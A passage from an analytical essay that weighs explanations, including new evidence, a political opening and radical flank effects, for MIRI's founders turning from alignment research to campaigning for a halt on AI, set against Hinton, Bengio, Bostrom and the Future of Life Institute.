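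The founders were pessimistic before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had published "Death with Dignity" eight months earlier, and the founders had given up on their main research programme in 2020. The failure of that programme better explains their gloom in 2021 and 2022, while the new models help to explain their urgency in 2023.

A reader of MIRI's strategy statement doubted that slow progress on alignment showed much. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. A field can look hopeless until somebody replaces a mistaken idea. Physicists in the late 19th century, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. If the reader is right, the failed research explains why the founders despaired but doesn't justify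 their near-certainty.

Good news has had less effect on them. The improved behaviour of Anthropic's models in 2025 did not soften their position, because they had never expected current models to show the worst problems. Yudkowsky has argued that the end point of AI development is easier to predict than the path to it. One reader of MIRI's communications strategy called this a "cop-out", since forecasts usually get harder over longer periods. Another replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 better than the weather in two months. The comparison only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records.

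On Yudkowsky's view, a new model can change how soon he expects disaster but hardly whether he expects it. So new evidence explains the timing of the founders' campaign better than the strength of their belief. This explanation is compatible with a Weberian account of the founders, but it competes with a Weberian account of their followers, because someone who became frightened by using GPT-4 has not submitted to anyone's authority.

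### The opening that ChatGPT created

MIRI attributes its turn to despair about research and new hope in politics. It wrote that until recently it had put much more hope in some solution that used aligned AI than in an international agreement. It describes the unexpectedly serious public response in 2023 as a shift in the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without sounding absurd.

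If a political opening caused the turn, established organisations and unrelated campaigners should have changed their demands at about the same time, and they did. In December 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* asked people in AI safety to reconsider slowing AI development, which they had mostly dismissed. It answered objections that Scott Alexander had collected, including that a slowdown would hold back the most careful companies and let reckless ones reach advanced AI first. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, shortly before Yudkowsky's TIME article.

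The opening surprised specialists. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she started PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible and that existential risk was too "weird" for a mass movement. She had asked them because a pause had polled well after the letter came out. They answered that the public might agree but did not care much about the issue.

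Several of the events on MIRI's list, including the company heads' statement in May 2023 and the Senate forum that autumn, came after Yudkowsky's TIME article asked for a halt in March 2023. They can explain why MIRI reorganised itself, but not why he wrote the article. In March he had less to go on, mainly the attention ChatGPT had attracted, a popular podcast interview he gave in February and his friends' reports of how outsiders reacted.

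An opportunity to raise money could also explain the turn. In its 2024 review, MIRI suggested that donors might find its new case easier to support because it was simpler and less technical. But it said it didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund a political campaign. MIRI had changed course more than a year before the review, so it risked its income rather than following money that donors had already offered.

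This explanation fits with Weber's, because a person with a message needs people who are ready to hear it. Talcott Parsons suggested that charismatic movements attract followers when familiar expectations break down. ChatGPT may have brought Yudkowsky an audience without giving people a reason to obey him.

### Radicals who help moderates

Another explanation is a division of labour between radicals and moderates. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines the term as the harm or benefit that a movement's radicals bring to its moderates. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders. Buck Shlegeris applies the same distinction to AI safety in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. His "radicals" include MIRI and PauseAI, which want costly restrictions on AI development, while "moderates" like him look for fairly cheap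 precautions that companies might accept.

Haines developed the idea by studying the American civil rights movement. He ranked seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) and tracked their outside income from 1952 to 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while that of the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors, alarmed by the radicals, had turned to the moderates. He also noted that during a racial crisis in 1964 and 1965, Congress passed major laws that met long-standing demands of moderate groups.

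Haines's data were poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank. Haines also left out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, though his argument relied on the fear they caused. Donors might also have given more to moderate groups simply because they had come to care about civil rights.

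Experiments can separate these causes. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about a group whose described tactics and aims differed from participant to participant, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. The table shows average support for the moderate climate group on a 100-point scale.

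| What the other group did | It wanted to phase out certain fossil fuel uses over 15 years | It wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Held peaceful marches and teach-ins | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Damaged property and threw stones at cars | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about four points on average, and the animal rights experiment found an effect of similar size. Both effects were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims made no reliable difference to support. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may have sharpened the contrast.

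A real protest had a similar effect. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil activists blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports a British experiment with 485 people in which a radical group likewise helped the moderates in a dispute over university catering.

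These results are hard to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose aims are radical but whose tactics are mostly books, briefings and plans for a legal march. In the climate experiment, a group with radical aims and moderate tactics raised support for the moderates by less than two points compared with a group that was moderate in every way, a difference that could easily be chance. Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes might change this. He wants governments to carry them out, but readers who took the TIME article as a call for violence may have reacted as if he were threatening it himself.

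Opponents can also weaken or reverse the benefit by persuading the public that radicals and moderates are the same. AI campaigners have a reason to prevent this. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence when a threat attributed to an activist put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI.

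Some people in AI safety think the founders have helped. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *tlevin's shortform* listed the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and "even Yudkowsky's TIME article" among the events that had made AI risk easier to discuss. But the founders can hardly have meant to act as a flank for moderates, since the success of company safety frameworks would not satisfy MIRI. The LessWrong post *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* makes the same point with a story about treasure hunters in a collapsing cave, where a falling rock might be a good reason to leave, but the moderates use it to persuade their reckless companions to put on a helmet.

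The turn could have produced a flank effect, making other people look moderate, without being caused by it. That would be compatible with Weber, because a charismatic leader can have this effect whether or not he wants to.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best test of whether a person had to be a founder to warn about AI's risks. They helped invent the methods behind modern AI, but neither had started the movement built around that concern. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely. He told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio signed the pause letter that March and told a Senate subcommittee in July that he too had sharply shortened his estimate.

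Both men gave the speed of AI's progress as a reason for changing their minds, which supports the view that evidence caused the turn. Their timing also fits the view that a political opportunity caused it, although their own warnings then increased that opportunity. Their change of mind can't explain the founders' earlier pessimism, because they spoke publicly a year or more after "Death with Dignity".

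Bengio and Hinton then took a different course from the founders. Bengio responded to the danger by building more institutions: he chaired an international scientific report on AI safety and started a non-profit to design safer AI. Hinton gave up a company post, as a Weberian prophet might, but people listened to him largely because of his scientific record. Progress in AI was enough to make both of them speak out, but it did not lead them to dismiss most of the field's safety work.

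### Nick Bostrom's case for going ahead

Nick Bostrom was an early figure in AI risk and has seen the same progress, yet he has moved away from the founders. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* called reducing existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal, secular perspective. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper that partly responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing.

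In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it doesn't kill them. Building it at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97%. At the 99.5% Yudkowsky once gave for his own death from AI, building it would cut life expectancy from 40 years to seven, so even under this model he shouldn't build it.

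People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 99% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best launch date would be about 16 years away, when the risk would be around 19%. If the risk started at 50%, the best delay would be about nine years. In his more elaborate models, the best strategy is often what he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing powerful AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

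Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer delay. But he warns that a badly run pause could drive AI work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He also allows that calls for a pause might bring money to safety research as "a more acceptable alternative", which is close to what Haines found. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent".

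Bostrom's case shows that new evidence did not push every early figure towards a halt. People's positions also depend on how likely they think disaster is, how fast they think safety research can improve and how much they value future generations. His case also rules out a crude version of Weber's pattern, which Weber never claimed, in which anyone who helped start a movement eventually turns against its institutions.

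### A pause without a revolt

Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and supported a pause through it. The institute's 2023 letter drew on many people's reputations, so readers did not have to trust one person's special insight. Anthropic, whose first large funding round Tallinn had led in 2021, was one of the companies the pause would stop.

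Their example supports the idea of a political opening, because an established organisation made a similar demand at the same time without a prophet to lead it. It also narrows what charisma could explain, since people could warn of extinction or ask for a pause without it. The founders went further by rejecting most of the field's existing safety work, and Yudkowsky partly justified this by citing his own ability to see what other researchers had missed.
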